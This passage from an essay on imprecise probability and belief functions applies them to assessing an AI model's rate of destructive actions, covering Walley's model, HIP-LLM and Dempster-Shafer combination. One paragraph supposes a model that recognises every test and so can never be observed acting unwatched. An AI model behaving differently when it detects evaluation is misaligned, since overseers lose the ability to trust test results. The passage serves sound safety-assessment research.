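Norton thinks every proof of this kind must be circular, since the premises of a valid argument are at least as strong as its conclusion. He limits the objection to conclusions that could have been false, but it is still too broad. People often learn from valid arguments for such conclusions, because premises can be easier to judge than the conclusion. Even someone who rejects additivity can learn from these proofs what else they must accept. To keep 0.57 and 0, an assessor has to set separate buying and selling prices, stop treating the numbers as estimates of truth, and accept that the support for a claim does not settle the support for its denial. This is easy if the numbers measure support, but very hard if 0.57 is meant as the assessor's best estimate of how likely the claim is to be true.

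### Redescribing the possibilities

An additive assessor must distribute the 0.43 among the possibilities. When no evidence shows how, the traditional guide is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities that one has no reason to distinguish.

Keynes, who gave the principle its name, showed in 1921 that it can give the same possibility different probabilities depending on how we list the alternatives. Suppose a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we have no idea which. The principle gives France a probability of 1/3. But if we group Ireland and Great Britain together as the British Isles, France gets 1/2. The same problem arises for the example model if each of the four untested kinds of task either triggers destructive actions or does not. If the possibilities are "none of them does" and "at least one does", the first gets 1/2. If we list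 how many do, from none to four, "none" gets 1/5. If we list every combination of kinds that do and don't, "none" gets 1/16.

The same problem arises with continuous quantities. Suppose the assessor knows only that the failure rate on the untested kinds of task lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. If all rates in that range are equally likely, the chance that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 is 9%. But the assessor could just as well describe the unknown as the average number of tasks per failure, which lies between 100 and 10,000. If all numbers in that range are equally likely, the chance that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 is 91%.

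Bayesians have several replies. Subjective Bayesians give up the principle and allow any additive prior, so the 9% and the 91% are simply two opinions. Objective Bayesians look for a prior that does not depend on the description. Jeffreys's prior is one, but it depends on how the evaluators plan to sample. It changes if they plan to stop after a fixed number of failures instead of a fixed number of runs. Pettigrew takes a third approach, proving that equal credences minimize the worst possible inaccuracy. But his proof takes the list of possibilities as given, and the dispute is over which list to use.

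### Support for neither side

Norton draws a more radical conclusion from Keynes's example. He considers the principle of indifference a truism and blames additivity for the contradiction. If our evidence supports "he is from France" exactly as much as "he is not from France", and likewise for Ireland and for Great Britain, an additive scale must give each country 1/2. The values of these three exclusive possibilities then sum to 3/2, which exceeds the maximum of 1. Norton instead gives every claim that is neither certain nor impossible the same neutral value, however one divides the possibilities. This value is not additive, since "Ireland or Great Britain" gets the same value as "Ireland" alone.

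Neutrality and additivity can conflict only when there are at least three possibilities. For one claim and its denial, a credence of 0.5 in each is both neutral and additive. But no additive credence can represent neutrality about many related claims at once.

A Bayesian can answer that nobody is ever that ignorant. "Ireland or Great Britain" is true whenever "Ireland" is, and in one other case, which seems to be a reason to believe it more. Norton responds by taking away more knowledge until the asymmetry disappears, for instance by supposing that we can't tell which list of possibilities is the basic one. Such ignorance may well be coherent, but the assessor isn't that ignorant, because they know a good deal about the untested tasks, including that the same model performed 3,000 others without a failure.

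Norton's positive view is more useful here. He accepts additive probability wherever facts about the situation, such as a random draw, justify it. The evaluators sampled the tested kinds of task roughly as the model will encounter them, which justifies a probability for the narrow claim. No comparable fact connects the tested kinds with the other 10%.

### Weight and resilience

Keynes also worried about the weight of evidence. The landlord and the tenant with the light bulbs both gave 0.5, but the weight of their evidence differed greatly.

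Bayesians reply that the difference appears in how the two probabilities of 0.5 respond to new evidence. Brian Skyrms called a probability resilient if it hardly changes as further information comes in, and Joyce argued in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005) that the weight of evidence shows mainly in this stability. The landlord's 0.5 is resilient, but the tenant's, given a uniform prior over the proportion of good bulbs, rises to 0.83 if nine of ten bulbs drawn are good. The difference is also visible in their distributions over that proportion, since the tenant's spreads over every value from 0 to 1, while the landlord's puts all its probability on one half.

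This is a strong reply, and it works well for the example model. With independent uniform priors, another 500 clean runs on the tested kinds would raise the probability of the narrow claim only from 95% to 97%, whereas 500 on the untested kinds would raise the probability of the full claim to about 91%, as calculated earlier. The additive assessor can thus identify which opinion rests on little evidence and which test would be worth running, without using a new kind of number.

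Resilience works less well for a claim that no available test addresses. Suppose the model recognises every test, so that evaluators can never produce a task in which it thinks nobody is watching. No evaluation that anyone can run will then change the assessor's credence about the model's behaviour on such tasks. Judged by its resilience, that credence seems as well supported as the landlord's 0.5, although it is based on almost no evidence.

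When measuring resilience, a Bayesian can include evidence that nobody can yet observe, such as a reliable reading of the model's intentions, which would certainly change the credence. But examining the next bulb would also change the landlord's 0.5, so resilience always depends on which evidence one allows. To calculate resilience for a test that nobody has designed, the assessor must also say how likely each result would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Those likelihoods may have no better basis than the credence they are supposed to explain.

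A distribution over failure rates avoids part of this difficulty. If the assessor learned nothing from the tests about the untested kinds, the distribution for their failure rate is the same after the tests as before. Anyone who sees both curves can tell that the evidence made no difference. This seems to me the best Bayesian answer, and it needs no imaginary tests. But someone has to show both curves, and reducing the second to a single figure hides whether the evidence made a difference.

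The reduction can also mislead. Suppose an assessor does not know even the order of magnitude of a failure rate, and spreads credence evenly over the ten orders of magnitude from 1 in 10 billion to 1. The median of that distribution is 1 in 100,000. But the probability that the next task fails is the mean, about 1 in 23, and nine tenths of that comes from rates above 1 in 10. Anyone who really holds this distribution should use the mean to bet on the next task. But the assessor chose the distribution to express ignorance, and it produced a rather alarming forecast. Adding a second distribution over possible distributions does not change this, because the result still averages out to a single distribution over failure rates.

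### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiments of 1961 suggest that people treat known and unknown chances differently when they act. In one of them, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

No additive credences can explain both choices, if the person simply wants the best chance of the prize. The first implies that P(red) is greater than P(black). The second implies that

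P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow),

and subtracting P(yellow) from both sides leaves P(black) greater than P(red). A distribution over the possible contents of the urn does not help, since it still averages to one probability for black.

Defenders of additivity can say that these people are making a mistake. A yellow ball has the same effect on both bets in the second choice, so it should not reverse the preference. Howard Raiffa added another argument in the same year. Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or on yellow has a chance of winning of exactly 1/3, whatever the urn contains. That is the same chance as betting on red, so it is hard to see why the unknown proportions should still put anyone off.

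Raiffa's trick depends on being able to bet on either colour for the same prize. A developer benefits from releasing a model if it is safe, but does not benefit equally from holding it back if it is dangerous. The expected benefit of tossing a coin between the two would therefore still depend on the unknown chance that the model is safe. Even so, the urn bets are better evidence about how people choose than about what they believe, since someone might give black a credence of exactly 1/3 and simply dislike betting on unknown odds.

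### What a person believes and what a document reports

The proofs of additivity concern one person's estimates and bets. They do not establish what that person should publish for readers with different priors and stakes.

Norton says that a subjective Bayesian's posterior is at best a mixture of evidence and opinion. Suppose two assessors of the example model accept the same test results and calculations. One is 90% confident that untested tasks behave like tested ones, the other is 10% confident, and both otherwise use independent uniform priors. They would report probabilities of 86% and 10% for the full claim. Both could be coherent, but a reader who sees only one figure can't tell how much of it came from the 3,000 runs. A strict Bayesian could give the reader more information by reporting the 95% that follows if the tasks are alike, the 0.7% that follows if they are unrelated, and their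 own view of which is more likely.

Another argument for publishing a single number is that others can check it against the model's record in use, whereas a wide range is harder to prove wrong. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised squared-error scoring, which rewards honest probabilities, to stop weather forecasters from adjusting their public forecasts to suit the way their employers rated them. A developer has a similar temptation to shade its forecasts. Checking a single number helps most with failures common enough to count, and helps little with a catastrophe that may never happen even if the model is dangerous.

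A regulator with a fixed threshold may also insist on one probability, even from an assessor who thinks belief need not be additive. Conversely, an assessor with a private credence of 0.785 in the full claim could publish 0.57 for the claim and 0 against it without contradiction, as long as the assessor explains that these figures measure how strongly the evidence supports each side. If readers took the 0 for a probability, they would conclude that the model cannot fail to meet its limit.

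## Ranges of probability instead of one number

An assessor can leave part of the scale unassigned and still use additive probability by working with many probability functions and reporting the lowest and highest probabilities they assign to each claim. For the example model, a standard method of this kind gives the narrow claim a range of about 0.80 to 1. The full claim gets a range of 0 to 1 unless the assessor assumes something about the untested tasks.

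### Credal sets

The philosopher Isaac Levi used the term credal set for a set of probability functions that together represent one state of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee. Each member holds ordinary additive credences and has an exact opinion about everything, but the members can disagree with one another. The lower probability of a claim is the smallest credence that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Since each member's credences in a claim and its denial sum to 1, it follows that

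upper probability of a claim = 1 − lower probability of its denial.

The assessor who gave the full claim 0.57 and its denial 0 broke the rules for credences, but the two numbers are valid as lower probabilities. They describe a committee whose credences in the full claim run from 0.57 to 1. That range is 0.43 wide, which is how much of the scale the assessor wanted to leave open.

To learn from evidence, the assessor drops any member that gave the evidence a probability of zero, applies Bayes's rule to each remaining member, and finds the new smallest and largest values. This requires the whole set because the ranges alone omit relations between probabilities that hold in every member. For a coin of unknown bias, heads and tails may each have a range of 0 to 1, but in every member their probabilities sum to 1, and one head is at least as likely as two in a row.

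A range may describe someone who has an exact credence but can't state it. Levi and the statistician Peter Walley were more interested in people whose evidence doesn't support an exact credence. Walley also interpreted the ends of the range as betting prices. The lower probability is the most a person would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, and the upper probability is the least they would sell one for. The Dutch book argument for additive credences assumes that these two prices are the same.

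Conservative Bayesian inference also uses a set of probabilities. It considers every prior that fits an assessor's statement and takes the worst answer. Walley's own models do not require such a statement as a starting point.

### Walley's model and the narrow claim

Walley's imprecise beta model uses all the priors of the form

Beta(*st*, *s*(1 − *t*)),

where *t* is the expected failure rate before testing and can be any number between 0 and 1. The other number, *s*, is the same for every prior in the set and controls how strongly the priors resist the data. Before the first run, the probability that it fails therefore has a range of 0 to 1. After *n* runs with *k* failures, the probability that the next run fails lies between

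*k*/(*n* + *s*) and (*k* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*).

It is as if the evaluators had done *s* extra runs without looking at the results. The lower end counts all these runs as clean, and the upper end counts them all as failures.

With *s* = 2, the expected failure rate of the example model on the tested kinds of task lies between 0 and 2/3,002, or about 1 in 1,500. The least favourable posterior is Beta(2, 3000), which gives the narrow claim a probability of

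1 − 0.999³⁰⁰¹ − 3,001 × 0.001 × 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.80.

The uniform prior would have given this same answer if one of the 3,000 runs had failed. The upper probability is 1 because, under some priors in the set, it is almost certain before any runs that the model never fails. The 95.0% from the uniform prior and the 98.6% from Jeffreys's prior both lie inside the range.

As *s* approaches zero, a single clean run makes it practically certain, under every prior in the set, that the model never fails. As *s* grows without limit, the effect of any number of runs on the probabilities shrinks to nothing. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, recommends setting *s* to 1 or 2, which is large enough for the range to include the answers from the usual single priors. With *s* = 1, the lower probability of the narrow claim is 0.95. This matches the 95% in the rule of three because, as Bernard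 shows, the ends of the range for *s* = 1 agree with the results of ordinary one-sided significance tests.

Bernard also uses the model to argue against the idea that reasonable priors always agree once the sample is large. After 100 trials in which an event never occurs, and with *s* = 1, the range of probabilities that its rate is below 1 in 1,000 is still 0.905 wide. An event with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have a 90.5% chance of not occurring in 100 trials, so its absence is very weak evidence that the rate is lower. After the example model's 3,000 runs, the range is only 0.05 wide.

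A general version of the model, for more than two kinds of outcome, addresses a problem with the principle of indifference: the probabilities it gives depend on how one lists the possible outcomes. Walley's *Inferences from Multinomial Data* starts from the requirement that conclusions should not depend on this list. Suppose someone draws six marbles from a bag of unknown contents, and one of them is red. With *s* = 2, the probability that the next marble is red lies between 1/8 and 3/8, however many other colours one distinguishes. A uniform prior gives 1/4 if the categories are "red" and "not red", but 1/5 if the list has four colours.

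### The full claim

The full claim is 0.9*a* + 0.1*b* < 0.001, and the 3,000 runs are evidence only about *a*. If the assessor assumes nothing about *b*, the set must include some probability distributions on which the untested kinds of task are certain never to cause a failure, and others on which they are certain always to cause one. The probability of the full claim then ranges from 0 to 1, and more runs on the tested kinds will not narrow that range.

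The range of 0 to 1 describes what the tests establish on their own, and any narrower range needs an assumption, which the assessor can state next to it. Suppose the assessor is willing to say that untested tasks are at most ten times as risky as tested ones. Then 0.9*a* + 0.1*b* is at most 1.9*a*, and the full claim is true whenever *a* is below about 0.00053. The least favourable posterior gives this a probability of 0.47. Other assumptions work in the same way:

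| What the assessor adds | Range for the full claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 1 |
| *b* is at most ten times *a* | 0.47 to 1 |
| *b* is at most 1 in 200 | 0.50 to 1 |
| *b* is at most equal to *a* | 0.80 to 1 |
| No limit on *b*, but 500 clean runs on the untested kinds | 0.57 to 1 |

The last row uses a separate imprecise beta model for *b*, again with *s* = 2, and treats the two rates as independent. It also requires the 500 runs to cover the four kinds in proportion to their use. With uniform priors, the same runs raised the probability of the full claim to 91%, so the range is considerably more conservative.

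An assessor may prefer to keep a single prior for each rate and use a range only for the credence that tested and untested tasks are exactly alike. With independent uniform priors, a credence between 0.5 and 0.9 gives a probability between 0.48 and 0.86. A reader who disagrees can see which judgement to change.

### A method for language models

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies probability ranges to real models. Its method, HIP-LLM, estimates how likely a model is to complete a given number of future tasks without failure. The assessor supplies the number of attempts and successes on each kind of task, each kind's share of actual use, and a range of prior opinions.

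HIP-LLM sorts tasks into domains, such as coding, and divides each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. Every subdomain has its own success rate, and the rates within a domain all come from one distribution,

Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν).

Here μ is the average success rate in the domain, and ν controls how closely the subdomains cluster around it. Results in one subdomain therefore affect the estimates for others in the same domain, but not in other domains. Since μ and ν are also unknown, each has its own prior, whose parameters the assessor gives as intervals. HIP-LLM repeats the calculation for many combinations of values from these intervals, weights the subdomains by their share of use, and reports the outer limits of the resulting distributions.

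The data came from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, which answered questions from two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. The clearest result is that a model's expected success rate can depend heavily on the mix of tasks. GPT-4o scored 0.91 on one reading benchmark and 0.55 on the other, so its expected success rate on reading tasks falls from about 0.87 to 0.59 as the share of the harder benchmark rises from 10% to 90%. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.90 and 0.84, so its rate falls only from 0.89 to 0.85. These scores call for some caution, because the paper's posterior curves place GPT-4o second of the four models on the harder benchmark, which does not fit a score of 0.55.

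A simulation with a known answer is more informative about the method. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues set the true success rate at 0.586 and generated 1,900 results. Even with the correct mix of tasks, the medians from the different priors ranged only from 0.574 to 0.582, which excludes the true rate. Such a range reflects disagreement about the prior but not sampling error. The combined 90% interval, which allows for both, ran from 0.545 to 0.610 and included the true rate. It was hardly wider than the interval from a single uniform prior, 0.549 to 0.606. In a larger simulation, two of the three reported ranges of medians lie outside their own 90% intervals, which is impossible, so those figures must contain a mistake.

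Turning an opinion into intervals is also hard. To express an expected success rate between 0.8 and 0.9, the paper lets one parameter of a beta distribution vary from 8 to 18 and the other from 2 to 4. But these intervals also allow the pair 8 and 4, whose expected rate is 0.67.

If the example model's untested kinds of task counted as subdomains in the same domain as the tested ones, HIP-LLM would estimate their failure rates entirely from the tested kinds. This still assumes that the untested kinds resemble the tested ones, though more flexibly. The method also requires the model to start each task with no memory of earlier ones, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude agents. Because they had no data on real use, they substituted the sizes of the benchmarks.

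### Decisions with a range

Suppose the developer of the example model can release it for the tested kinds of task only, so that the narrow claim is the one that matters. Releasing the model is worth 1 if the claim is true and −50 if it is false, and withholding it is worth 0. If the claim has probability *p*, the expected value of release is

*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 51*p* − 50,

which is positive only if *p* is above 50/51, or about 0.98. With the uniform prior the expected value is −1.5, so the developer should withhold the model. With Jeffreys's prior it is 0.27, so the developer should release it. With the range of 0.80 to 1, it lies anywhere between −9.1 and 1.

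There are several rules for choosing in such a case:

- **Worst-case expected value:** take the lowest expected value of each option over the whole set, and choose the option for which this is highest. Release has −9.1 and withholding has 0, so the developer withholds.
- **E-admissibility**, Levi's rule: an option is permissible if at least one member of the set ranks it best. Both options pass.
- **Maximality**, Walley's rule: an option is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected value according to every member. Again both pass.

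The last two rules always agree when there are only two options, but can differ when there are more. Suppose the developer could also release the model to half the users, which would halve any gain or loss and then subtract a fixed 0.1. Half release is not E-admissible, because at every probability in the set either full release or withholding is better. But maximality permits it, because neither alternative is better throughout the set. Half release is better than withholding if *p* is above 0.984, and better than full release if *p* is below 0.976. Levi's rule seems preferable here, since the developer can tell that half release is a mistake without knowing the right probability.

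Neither permissive rule would have stopped this developer from releasing the model after a clean test of any length. The upper probability was 1 before the first run and is still 1 after 3,000 clean runs. The permissive rules can still block release when the evidence is bad. A single failure in the 3,000 runs would have changed the range to about 0.58 to 0.95, and withholding would then have been the better choice under every member.

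The worst-case rule gives a definite answer, but with *s* = 2 it requires more testing than either single prior:

| Method | Probability of the narrow claim after 3,000 clean runs | Clean runs needed before release |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys's prior | 98.6% | about 2,720 |
| Uniform prior | 95.0% | about 3,930 |
| Imprecise beta model, *s* = 1, worst case | 95.0% | about 3,930 |
| Imprecise beta model, *s* = 2, worst case | 80% | about 5,850 |

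The same rule explains the choices many people make with Ellsberg's urn, and no single set of additive credences can. Red has a probability of exactly 1/3, while black's ranges from 0 to 2/3, so red has the better worst case. "Black or yellow" has a probability of exactly 2/3, while that of "red or yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1, so "black or yellow" has the better worst case.

If the assessor assumes nothing, the expected value of release for the full claim ranges from −50 to 1. The worst-case rule then forbids release, however well the model does on the tested kinds of task. A regulator might want that result. But an assessor who has good reason to expect the untested kinds of task to resemble the tested ones, and doesn't use that to narrow the set of probabilities, will give up benefits to guard against a possibility that nobody takes seriously.

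### Ranges that never narrow

If a range starts at 0 to 1, evidence may never narrow it. Take two hypotheses, one of which must be true, and let *h* be a member's prior for the first. If the evidence has probability *p*₁ on the first hypothesis and *p*₂ on the second, the member's posterior is

*p*₁*h* / (*p*₁*h* + *p*₂(1 − *h*)).

As *h* runs from 0 to 1, this expression also runs from 0 to 1, however strongly the evidence favours one side. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 1,000 raises one member's probability from one in a million to about one in a thousand, but the set always has other members that started much lower. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia. Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that it is a general problem for people who include every credence function compatible with their evidence.

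Walley accepted that nothing can be learned from a starting point of complete ignorance, and recommended what he called near-ignorance. The imprecise beta model, for example, starts with a range of 0 to 1 for the next run, but it leaves out some priors, such as those that are almost entirely concentrated on a failure rate of 1 in 100. That is why 500 clean runs could move the full claim from a range of 0 to 1 to one of 0.57 to 1. If the assessor had included every possible prior for *b*, the same runs would not have changed the range. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, also argues that inertia does not affect a large class of imprecise credences. Others would change the updating rule so that it discards any prior that gave the evidence an extremely low probability.

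A serious weakness of near-ignorance is that it can prevent learning from imperfect observations. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005), in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, proved that under Walley's model, observations give no information about the next outcome if every outcome has some chance, however small, of being recorded as any other. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, extended the result to near-ignorant sets in general.

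This matters for AI evaluations because graders make mistakes. Suppose the grader of the example model's runs misses one destructive action in 100. The set includes priors that put almost all the probability on the model always failing. Under such a prior, the best explanation of a clean run is that the grader missed the failure. The range for the next run therefore stays at 0 to 1, even after 3,000 clean runs.

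But a grader this good would miss 3,000 failures in a row with a probability of only 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰⁰. To go on believing that the model always fails, someone would have to start out even more certain of it than that. If the assessor leaves out only the priors with an expected failure rate above 99%, the lower probability of the narrow claim returns to about 0.80. Piatti and colleagues similarly suggest that statisticians look for weak prior beliefs that are nevertheless stronger than near-ignorance. The range then no longer starts at exactly 0 to 1, so the assessor must admit to knowing something in advance, but this is a minor drawback for someone testing a working product.

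### Ranges that widen

Learning something can also widen a range. Statisticians call this dilation, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied it in detail in 1993. The philosopher Roger White illustrated it in 2010 with a puzzle about a coin. Suppose you have no idea whether a claim is true. Someone who does know writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. They paint over the heads and tails markings and toss the coin, and it lands with the claim facing up.

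Before the toss, your credence in heads was exactly 0.5. Now you know that the coin shows heads if and only if the claim is true, so your credence in heads must equal your credence in the claim, which has a range of 0 to 1. If the denial had landed face up, the range for heads would also have been 0 to 1. White thinks this is absurd, because if you know you will have a certain attitude whatever you learn, you should apparently have it already.

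The usual reply is that each member of the committee behaves sensibly. A member whose credence in the claim is 0.9 moves to a credence in heads of 0.9 if the claim lands face up and 0.1 if its denial does, and these average to the original 0.5. Both results leave the same range of credences in heads, but they leave different sets of probability functions because they move each member in opposite directions. The result is also relevant to heads for every member except one whose credence in the claim is exactly 0.5.

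I find this convincing as a defence of the arithmetic, but dilation can still cause practical trouble. Suppose every member has a credence of 0.9 that a model is safe, and evaluators try a new lie detector on it. If the detector's accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%, the range becomes 0 to 1 whether the result is "safe" or "unsafe". An assessor who follows the worst-case rule might pay not to see the result. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone with additive credences never expects to lose by looking at free evidence, but because of dilation this can fail for ranges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele have argued that part of Good's result still holds for them.

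The modest assumption that the detector is right between 50% and 90% of the time removes most of the problem. The range then becomes 0.90 to 0.99 after a result of "safe" and 0.50 to 0.90 after "unsafe". The example also shows that the width of a range does not reliably measure the weight of evidence, since the assessor had more evidence after the test than before, whatever the result.

### Elga's bets

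In 2010 Adam Elga argued that people with ranges cannot make sensible choices one after another. Suppose someone offers you two bets on a coin of unknown bias:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | −10 | +15 |
| Second bet | +15 | −10 |
| Both together | +5 | +5 |

If the probability of heads has a range of 0 to 1, each bet's expected value ranges from −10 to 15. The permissive rules allow you to refuse the first bet and then the second, and the worst-case rule, applied to each bet separately, requires you to refuse both. But anyone who refuses both gives up a guaranteed gain of 5. Elga concluded that no rule for choosing with ranges could forbid refusing both, and that credences should therefore be exact.

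He later acknowledged that some rules do forbid refusing both bets, after Jake Chandler, and also Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, pointed this out. Bradley and Steele reply that those rules have odd consequences in other cases, and that a rule can acceptably permit refusing both bets without requiring it. If you know which bets are coming, the simplest remedy is to choose a plan for the whole sequence. The worst case is then 5 for accepting both bets, compared with 0 for refusing both. A regulator who applies the worst-case rule separately to several linked decisions can make the same mistake, and can avoid it by planning those decisions together.

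Even if there were no good rule for making decisions with ranges of probability, that would not settle whether beliefs should be ranges or single numbers. People also make awkward sequences of choices when they cannot compare two careers or two works of art, but we don't conclude from this that every career or work of art has an exact value.

### Accuracy and the edges of the set

It is hard to say what makes one range more accurate than another. Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no real-valued score for ranges can be strictly proper, the condition that defenders of additive credence now rely on in their accuracy argument. Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler have proposed a weaker condition that a score for ranges can meet. The practical worry for a developer is that a range of 0 to 1 is never wrong, so a score that only penalized mistakes would reward giving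 that range, even though it conveys no information.

A long record can still provide evidence against narrower ranges. If an assessor sets the lower probability of many independent claims at 0.8 and only half turn out true, the lower probabilities were too high. As with single probabilities, this check works for common failures but not for catastrophes.

The other complaint is that the ends of a range are themselves exact. If the evidence is too thin to justify a probability of exactly 0.95, it can hardly justify a lower limit of exactly 0.80. A set of sets could express doubt about the limits, but it would have exact limits of its own. Jon Williamson thinks it is better to stop at a single probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though, every model of belief simplifies, and one should add only as much complexity as the problem requires. Lyon (2017) treats sets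 of credences as models of vague opinion and adds a single best guess to the range.

Under the worst-case rule, a developer with 4,500 clean runs may release the example model if *s* is 1 but not if *s* is 2, and the test results give no reason to prefer either value. The choice of *s* thus causes the same kind of dispute as the choice between the uniform prior and Jeffreys's prior. But the range for *s* = 1 always lies inside the range for *s* = 2, so an assessor can report both and let the reader decide how much caution to apply. The assumption about *b* matters far more, because it can move the lower probability of the full claim from 0 to 0.80.

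## Belief functions: separating support, counter-support and ignorance

A range of probabilities represents ignorance with many additive functions. A belief function needs only one set of numbers that add up to 1, but the assessor can leave part of that total uncommitted. The assessor who gave the full claim 0.57 and its denial 0 can therefore report the remaining 0.43 as ignorance.

The statistician Arthur Dempster developed the mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book, so most people call it Dempster-Shafer theory. *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (Shafer, 2016) connects it with the work of George Hooper, a seventeenth-century bishop who calculated how far to trust witnesses. Suppose a neighbour tells you that a tree has fallen on your car, and you think there is a 0.8 chance that they are reliable. Their report settles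 the matter if they are reliable, but otherwise you learn nothing from it, because unreliable witnesses are sometimes right. The report therefore gives the claim 0.8 support and its denial none. If a second, independent witness with a reliability of 0.5 said the same, the support would rise to 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, since the claim lacks support only if both witnesses are unreliable.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

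The assessor starts with a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. Additive probability divides a total of 1 among the single possibilities, while a belief function divides it among sets of them. The share that a set receives is its mass. It represents evidence that the truth lies somewhere in the set, without indicating where. Mass on the set of all the possibilities represents ignorance, because the truth must lie there anyway. If m(B) is the mass on the set B, then

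Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over every B that lies wholly inside A,

Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over every B that overlaps A = 1 − Bel(not A).

Belief, Bel, counts only the mass that guarantees a claim. Plausibility, Pl, counts all the mass that is compatible with it.

Suppose an auditor studies logs from a trial of the example model and concludes that the model exceeds the limit of 1 failure in 1,000 tasks. The logs do not record which tools the model was using, and the assessor thinks there is only a 0.3 chance that the logs are reliable. There are three possibilities: the model meets the limit, exceeds it because of unfamiliar tools, or exceeds it for some other reason. Based on the audit, the assessor assigns a mass of 0.3 to the set of the last two possibilities and 0.7 to the set of all three. Belief that the model exceeds the limit is then 0.3. Belief that it does so because of unfamiliar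 tools is 0, but the plausibility of this is 1. An assessor using additive probability would have to divide the 0.3 between the two causes.

The evidence from the 3,000 runs works the same way. The assessor was 60% confident that the runs represent deployment, so the mass on the full claim is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. The other 0.43 goes to the set containing both the claim and its denial.

| | Belief | Plausibility |
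|---|---|---|
| Full claim | 0.57 | 1 |
| Its denial | 0 | 0.43 |

This treats the 0.95 as support for the claim, with no support for its denial, like the range of 0.95 to 1 that Walley's model gave the narrow claim with *s* = 1. If the 0.95 came from a uniform prior instead, the other 0.05 would be the probability that the claim is false. The denial would get 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, leaving 0.40 for ignorance.

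For a single body of evidence, belief and plausibility look just like lower and upper probabilities. Shafer regards them as part of a different theory, and the difference shows when an assessor combines evidence.

### Combining the tests with an audit

Here "safe" means the full claim and "unsafe" means its denial. Dempster's rule combines the tests with the audit by multiplying each mass from one source by each mass from the other. It assigns each product to the intersection of the two sets that held those masses.

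| | Audit: unsafe, 0.3 | Audit: no view, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests: safe, 0.57 | conflict: 0.57 × 0.3 = 0.171 | safe: 0.57 × 0.7 = 0.399 |
| Tests: no view, 0.43 | unsafe: 0.43 × 0.3 = 0.129 | no view: 0.43 × 0.7 = 0.301 |

The product of 0.171 would be assigned to the model being both safe and unsafe, which is impossible. Dempster's rule discards this product, called the conflict, and divides the other three by 1 − 0.171 = 0.829 so that they add up to 1. Ronald Yager proposed adding the conflict to ignorance instead.

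| | Safe | Unsafe | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Yager's rule | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.47 |

Discarding the conflict makes sense if the sources are like independent witnesses. Two reliable sources cannot contradict each other, so the assessor has learned that at least one of them is unreliable. Yager's rule seems better when the contradiction suggests that something is wrong with the assessment itself, for instance that the auditor and the evaluators meant different things by a destructive action. But its result can depend on the order in which the evidence is combined. Suppose a third source supports "safe" to degree 0.5. Under Yager's rule, belief in "safe" is 0.64 if this source comes last and 0.55 if it comes before the audit. Dempster's rule gives 0.72 either way.

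Both rules require independent sources. Suppose a second team reanalyses the same 3,000 runs and also arrives at 0.57. If the assessor counts this as new evidence, belief in the full claim rises to 1 − 0.43² = 0.82, although nobody has run another test. Critics complained that the theory left independence to intuition, while the ordinary probability calculus defines it. Shafer replies that a Bayesian must also judge, without the calculus, whether the way a fact came to light affects what to infer from it. He proposes re-sorting dependent evidence into independent pieces. Here the assessor would count the runs once and treat only the two teams' judgements as separate.

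### Expert opinions about catastrophe

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends belief and plausibility for a question with far less data, whether AI will cause a catastrophe. It begins with a six-sided die. You have seen only three of the sides, one with a star and two blank. Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have one. Plausibility is 4/6, because all three unseen sides might have stars too. Someone who wants a probability might say 1/3, the proportion of stars among the sides seen.

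Lohn writes an expert's opinion as a triplet [C, N, I], which stands for certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. The die's triplet, with a star in place of catastrophe, is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To recover a probability, Lohn uses

*p* = C / (C + N).

In an earlier study, a group of sceptics had put the probability of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 0.001, and a concerned group had put it at 0.25. Lohn shows that the two groups could still have the same belief in catastrophe:

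| | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.9985 |

With these triplets, the groups would agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. This is only a mathematical possibility. Lohn thinks the groups' beliefs probably did differ, because the concerned group gave weight to cases where more intelligent species had wiped out others, while the sceptics gave weight to how slowly sweeping changes tend to happen.

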